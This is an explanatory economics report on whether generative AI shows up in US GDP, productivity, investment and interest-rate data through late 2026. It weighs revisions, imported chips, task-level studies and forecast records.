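The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) published the 4.3% figure in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The economy grew by 1.1% in three months, which would add up to 4.3% if it continued for a year. Growth in a single quarter can be misleading because it varies so much. A chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. Firms rushed to import goods early that year, before new tariffs took effect, which shifted measured growth from one quarter to the next.

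Growth over longer periods is closer to its usual rate. GDP grew by about 2% from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, and by about 2.2% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The second figure assumes growth of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, as BEA reported in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026).

The BEA and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which measures productivity, revise their figures as better data arrive. Some recent revisions have been larger than the yearly effect most economists expect from AI.

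| Quarter | GDP growth, earlier estimate | GDP growth, later estimate | Productivity growth, earlier estimate | Productivity growth, later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2025 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Second, 2026 | 1.5% | 2.2% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Third, 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% | 3.6% | |

The latest GDP revision came largely from a change in software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). Statisticians divide spending by a price index to get real output, so when BLS lowered its estimate of software prices, the same spending counted as more software. Gross domestic income, the total of what people and firms earn, grew 4.4%. This also suggests a strong quarter, but statisticians adjust income for inflation with the same GDP price data, so it is not an independent check on the software revision. BEA will publish a third estimate on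 23 December.

BLS calculated the 3.6% productivity figure before BEA revised GDP upward. Output in the business sector outside farming rose by 3.7% and hours by 0.1%, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). If the whole revision came from this sector, which produces about three quarters of GDP, productivity growth in the quarter was closer to 5%. Productivity growth over the year to the third quarter was 2.1%, or about 2.4% with the same adjustment.

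Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. The increase is worth explaining, but it only returns growth to about its average since 1947. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* puts growth at 2.6% a year since the end of 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Productivity had fallen during 2022, so counting from the end of that year makes the acceleration look larger.

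TFP, which excludes the contribution of extra equipment, would be a better guide to AI's effect, but BLS takes longer to produce it. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries*, with results for 2025, came out only in November 2026. The San Francisco Fed found modest TFP growth, which implies that much of the recent gain in output per hour came from investment. For example, if capital per hour grows by 2.5% a year and capital receives a third of income, it adds about 0.8 points to labour productivity growth. If labour productivity grows by 2.1%, the remaining 1.3 points come from TFP and changes in workers' skills.

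### How much of the gain comes from using AI

Erik Brynjolfsson, a co-author of the J-curve study, argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI's gains had become visible. He estimated that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. BLS's first full estimate, a month later, was 2.2%, and its next was 2.1%, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. Both figures are below the 3.0% that CME Group reports for 2024, when fewer firms used AI.

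In late 2025, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming used surveys of how much time workers save with generative AI to estimate that it had raised US labour productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release, or about half a percentage point a year. They also found that productivity had accelerated more in industries where workers reported larger time savings. The estimate assumes that workers turn the time they save into output. Productivity in the industries that adopted AI first may also have been accelerating for other reasons.

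Hulten's formula gives a smaller number. Karger and colleagues estimate that generative AI assisted 3.35% of work hours in 2024. Multiplying that share by Acemoglu's cost saving of 14.4% gives a total TFP gain of about 0.5%, or a quarter of a percentage point a year over the two years after ChatGPT's release. AI use could explain between a third and two thirds of the 0.7-point acceleration, if the reported savings are real.

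In a survey of almost 6,000 executives in four countries, Yotzov and colleagues found that more than 80% saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity over the previous three years. Those surveyed expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote in early 2026 that AI was everywhere except in the macroeconomic data, echoing Solow's remark about computers. According to AI Frontiers in May 2026, the sceptics were "winning on points", partly because patents per researcher had not begun to rise and wage gaps between occupations had not narrowed.

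Several other causes could explain faster productivity growth:

- **The business cycle.** Firms often meet a rise in demand with the staff they have and hire later, so productivity jumps and then falls back. The Productivity Institute attributes the 4.9% gain in the third quarter of 2025 to strong output with little growth in hours, at a time when uncertain policy made firms cautious about hiring.
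- **Labour supply.** Falling immigration slows the growth of hours, which leaves more equipment for each worker. If hours grow half a point more slowly and the capital stock does not change, productivity grows about 0.17 points faster.
- **The mix of workers.** Suppose 90 workers produce 100 units each and ten beginners produce 50. If firms stop employing five of the beginners, average output rises from 95 to about 97.4, or 2.5%, though nobody works any better. AI may itself be one reason that firms hire fewer beginners.

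Inflation somewhat supports the cyclical explanation. If AI were greatly expanding what the economy could produce, prices should rise more slowly. Instead, consumer prices excluding food and energy rose by 3.3% in the year to October 2026. Christopher Rupkey of the research firm FWDBONDS blames "old-fashioned economic demand pressures", according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). But tariffs and the war with Iran have also raised prices, and business labour costs per unit of output fell by 0.7% in the third quarter. There could be a supply gain that is too small to offset the other pressures on prices.

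Labour's share of business output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. Hourly pay rose 1.0% after inflation over the year, while output per hour rose 2.1%. Models of automation predict this pattern, but the share has been falling since about 2000, long before generative AI.

### Data centres and imported chips

According to the first estimate, business investment other than housing grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter, and investment in information processing equipment grew by 37.4% (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). These figures overstate what data centres add to GDP because much of the equipment comes from abroad.

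GDP measures what a country produces, so if a US firm spends $100 million on chips made in Taiwan, the purchase adds nothing to US GDP. Investment rises by $100 million, but so do imports, which BEA subtracts. If the firm instead spends the money on American builders and electricians, GDP rises by the full amount.

The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software, about 4% of GDP, accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. Excluding this investment, GDP grew at an annual rate of 0.1%. Furman's figure includes imported equipment, and he noted that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries grow. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, later subtracted imports and concluded that AI investment had added "basically zero" to US growth in 2025.

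In a rough calculation for the third quarter of 2026, if equipment and software each make up 2% of GDP, equipment growth of 37.4% contributes about 0.75 percentage points to annualised GDP growth, and software growth of 9.6% contributes about 0.2. The net contribution depends on how much of this investment was imported.

| Share of the extra equipment that is imported | Contribution of equipment and software to GDP growth |
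|---|---|
| None | 0.9 points |
| Half | 0.6 points |
| Three quarters | 0.4 points |
| All | 0.2 points |

Even the top row is less than a quarter of the 4.3% total. But the calculation uses the first estimate of software investment, which BEA has since raised, and leaves out data-centre buildings. Data-centre construction also competes with other projects. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, says data centres crowded out home building, which fell by 3.3%, while Wiseman attributes the fall to high mortgage rates.

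Consumer spending contributed more, accounting for almost three of the 4.3 points, because it grew by 4.2% and makes up over two thirds of the economy. AI may have contributed to this spending too. Richer households did most of the extra spending after a rise in the stock market, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). AI shares have since fallen, and the effect could reverse.

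AI investment also has to keep rising to add to GDP growth. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs model in which yearly spending on AI infrastructure rises from about $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. The increase averages $167 billion a year, or about 0.5% of current US GDP. If firms spent all of it in the United States and imported half the equipment, it would add about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth. If spending stayed at $765 billion a year, it would add nothing to growth.

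Chips also wear out or become obsolete within several years. GDP includes spending on replacements, so part of the measured output only keeps the stock of computers from shrinking. Wang and Chen conclude that spending has outrun revenue in some parts of the industry, so some of the new capacity may do little for productivity.

### Why gains shrink between the task and the economy

Gains from using AI should appear first in software development. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only about 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. He and co-authors (2026) found that the number of pull requests per developer doubled at one firm. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues check before accepting.

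The gap between a 180% rise in coding and a 30% rise in releases fits the weak-link formula. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and the other work behind a release is 0.5, these figures imply that coding has a weight of about 36% in the process, with testing, design and decisions about what to build making up the rest. Even unlimited code would then raise releases by only 56%, unless AI also improved the other steps or developers shifted their time to them. The calculation assumes that 180% is typical, though it is the upper end of the results.

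Counts of code changes or lines of code can also rise without any gain in useful output, because developers may split the same work into smaller changes and AI can write longer code than a person would for the same purpose. Experiments that assign AI access at random avoid some of these problems.

In the largest such study of programmers, Cui, Demirer and colleagues found that access to an AI assistant increased completed tasks by 26% among 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company. In a much smaller trial in early 2025, the research group METR found that 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on 246 tasks in their own projects when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed that it had made them 20% faster. The tools have since improved greatly, and METR said in 2026 that developers had probably become faster with them. It also found that many developers no longer wanted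 to work without AI, which makes a fair comparison harder. The 2025 trial still matters because its developers misjudged their own time savings, and survey-based estimates rely on such judgments.

Outside programming, the measured gains are smaller. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues randomly gave Microsoft's AI assistant to some office workers at 66 firms. Regular users spent about two fewer hours a week on email, but the researchers found no change in the number or kinds of tasks people did. Humlum and Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but the study found almost no effect on their earnings or hours.

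A large time saving on one task can add little to GDP. A programmer who spends 30% of the week writing code and uses AI to do it in half the time saves 15% of the week. If a third of the saved time goes to checking the AI's code, 10% of the week is left. If half of that goes into extra work, output rises by about 5%. Software is around 2% of US GDP, so a 5% gain there would add 0.1% to GDP.

Some gains also come at a competitor's expense. If AI helps two companies write twice as many sales emails to the same customers, their staff produce more, but total sales may hardly change. The weak response of downloads suggests something similar for apps, since people have limited time to try them.

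### What GDP leaves out

GDP includes a free chatbot only through the adverts, subscriptions and investment that pay for it. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated the benefit to users by asking Americans how much money they would need to give up generative AI for a month. The average was about $98, which over a year and some 82 million users comes to $97 billion for 2024, or 0.3% of GDP. Spread over the two years since ChatGPT's release, that would add less than 0.2 percentage points a year to growth.

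Adding this benefit to GDP is not quite fair, because people value almost everything at more than its price, and GDP leaves out the difference. For example, it doesn't include the large sum a household would demand to go without running water. GDP can even fall when a free service replaces a paid one, as when a student replaces a tutor with a free chatbot.

Official price indexes may also miss improvements in quality. If software prices actually fall five percentage points a year faster than the index shows, and software is 2% of GDP, real growth is 0.1 percentage points higher than reported. The November 2026 revision was an error of this kind. The effect is smaller for AI services that firms buy as inputs, because the benefit of a law firm's better chatbot should already appear in the value of its legal work.

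The third omission, the unmeasured investment behind the J-curve, lowered measured TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year in the period to 2017. Together the three omissions amount to roughly half a point a year, and one point is possible if AI has increased all of them. If AI adds half a point to measured growth, the unmeasured gain could be just as large. But much of the gap existed before generative AI and lowered earlier growth figures too, so only an increase in the gap could hide an acceleration. Economists examined the same explanation for the slow growth after 2004 and found that the unmeasured benefits of the internet were far too small to account for it.

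Mismeasurement cannot hide explosive growth either, because the official figures would have to understate growth by more than 20 percentage points a year. Like the J-curve, it does not change forecasts of the official figures, but people may be gaining more from AI than those figures show.

### What interest rates imply

Financial markets offer a test that does not depend on this year's GDP. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which should push up interest rates today. Economists write the relationship as

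*r* ≈ *ρ* + *θg*

where *r* is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), *ρ* measures how impatient people are, *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person, and *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they grow richer. If *ρ* is 1% and *θ* is 1, growth of 2% goes with a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% with a rate of 31%.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish apply this reasoning to AI in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They add that fear of an AI catastrophe should also raise rates, because people who expect to die soon have little reason to save. High long-term rates could therefore reflect expectations of either rapid growth or catastrophe, but low rates suggest that investors expect neither soon. They also present evidence that countries with higher real rates tended to grow faster afterwards.

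In 2025 the US government paid about 2.5% above inflation to borrow for thirty years, far below what explosive growth would imply. The rate had risen from below zero at the end of 2021, but inflation explains the rise better than AI does. Most of it came in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, when the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. In November 2026 investors expected the Fed to raise its short-term rate in December and again in early 2027, also because of inflation.

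The test is much better at ruling out that investors are confident of explosive growth than at ruling out that they see a moderate chance of it. Suppose an investor sees a 10% chance of explosive growth within ten years. If it happens, the investor will be so rich when a thirty-year bond matures that the repayment will be worth almost nothing to them. That chance makes the bond worth about 10% less to them today, and a price 10% lower raises its annual yield by only 0.35 percentage points.

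| Chance of explosive growth | Rise in the thirty-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 points |
| 25% | 1 point |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points |

Changes of a point or less are hard to detect among other influences on rates, such as government deficits, ageing populations and central banks' bond purchases. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected even rapid AI progress to raise growth by only about a point, which would be too little to see in rates. Market rates are therefore consistent with the median economist's forecast, and also with Davidson's 10% or Clancy's 10 to 20%. They are harder to reconcile with Besiroglu's 65%, but that figure assumes AI that can do most or all human work, and an investor could accept it while doubting that such AI will arrive before the bond matures.

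The test also depends on savers expecting to share in the growth. Someone who expects AI to take their job and enrich the owners of data centres has a reason to save more, which would lower interest rates. Investors may be wrong too, in which case interest rates reflect their beliefs but are not evidence about the future of AI.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Experts have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it an 8.6% chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

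Forecasts of US growth in 2026 have also been too low, though by much less. In the last quarter of 2025, the Philadelphia Fed's panel expected growth of 1.8% for 2026. The Atlanta Fed's running estimate for the fourth quarter of 2026 is 2.9% (Chinn 2026, *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP*). If that proves right, average GDP in 2026 will be about 2.4% higher than in 2025, so the panel's forecast was about 0.6 points too low. CBO's forecast of 2.2% will probably be too low as well. For the third quarter, economists expected 2.5% in August and 3% just before the first official estimate of 3.4%, which BEA then raised to 4.3%.

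One year's error is weak evidence about a forecaster's method. Economists were slow to notice the productivity boom of the late 1990s and then too optimistic for much of the period after 2005. In 2026 they underestimated consumer spending and AI investment, but neither error shows that they had underestimated how much people gain from using AI.

Brynjolfsson bet Robert Gordon, a well-known sceptic about new technology, that US productivity would grow by more than 1.8% a year during the 2020s. It has grown by 2.2% a year so far, and growth would have to fall to about 1% a year until the end of 2029 for Gordon to win. But productivity was already growing quickly in 2020, 2021 and 2024, when AI could have contributed only a little, so Brynjolfsson could win for reasons unrelated to AI.

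The simulations with the highest growth rates have been less accurate, since growth is far below the 23% that GATE simulated for 2027. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 percentage points a year is almost impossible to check, because it is a tenth the size of the revision to second-quarter GDP.

Underestimating AI's test scores would lead economists to underestimate growth only if their growth forecasts depended heavily on AI's abilities, and the forecasts in the survey barely depend on them. Test scores also exclude most of what has limited the gains in software, such as review, the choice of what to build and the number of customers. Faster progress affects GDP more directly when it leads companies to build more data centres, so economists who underestimate AI's progress probably also underestimate this source of growth.
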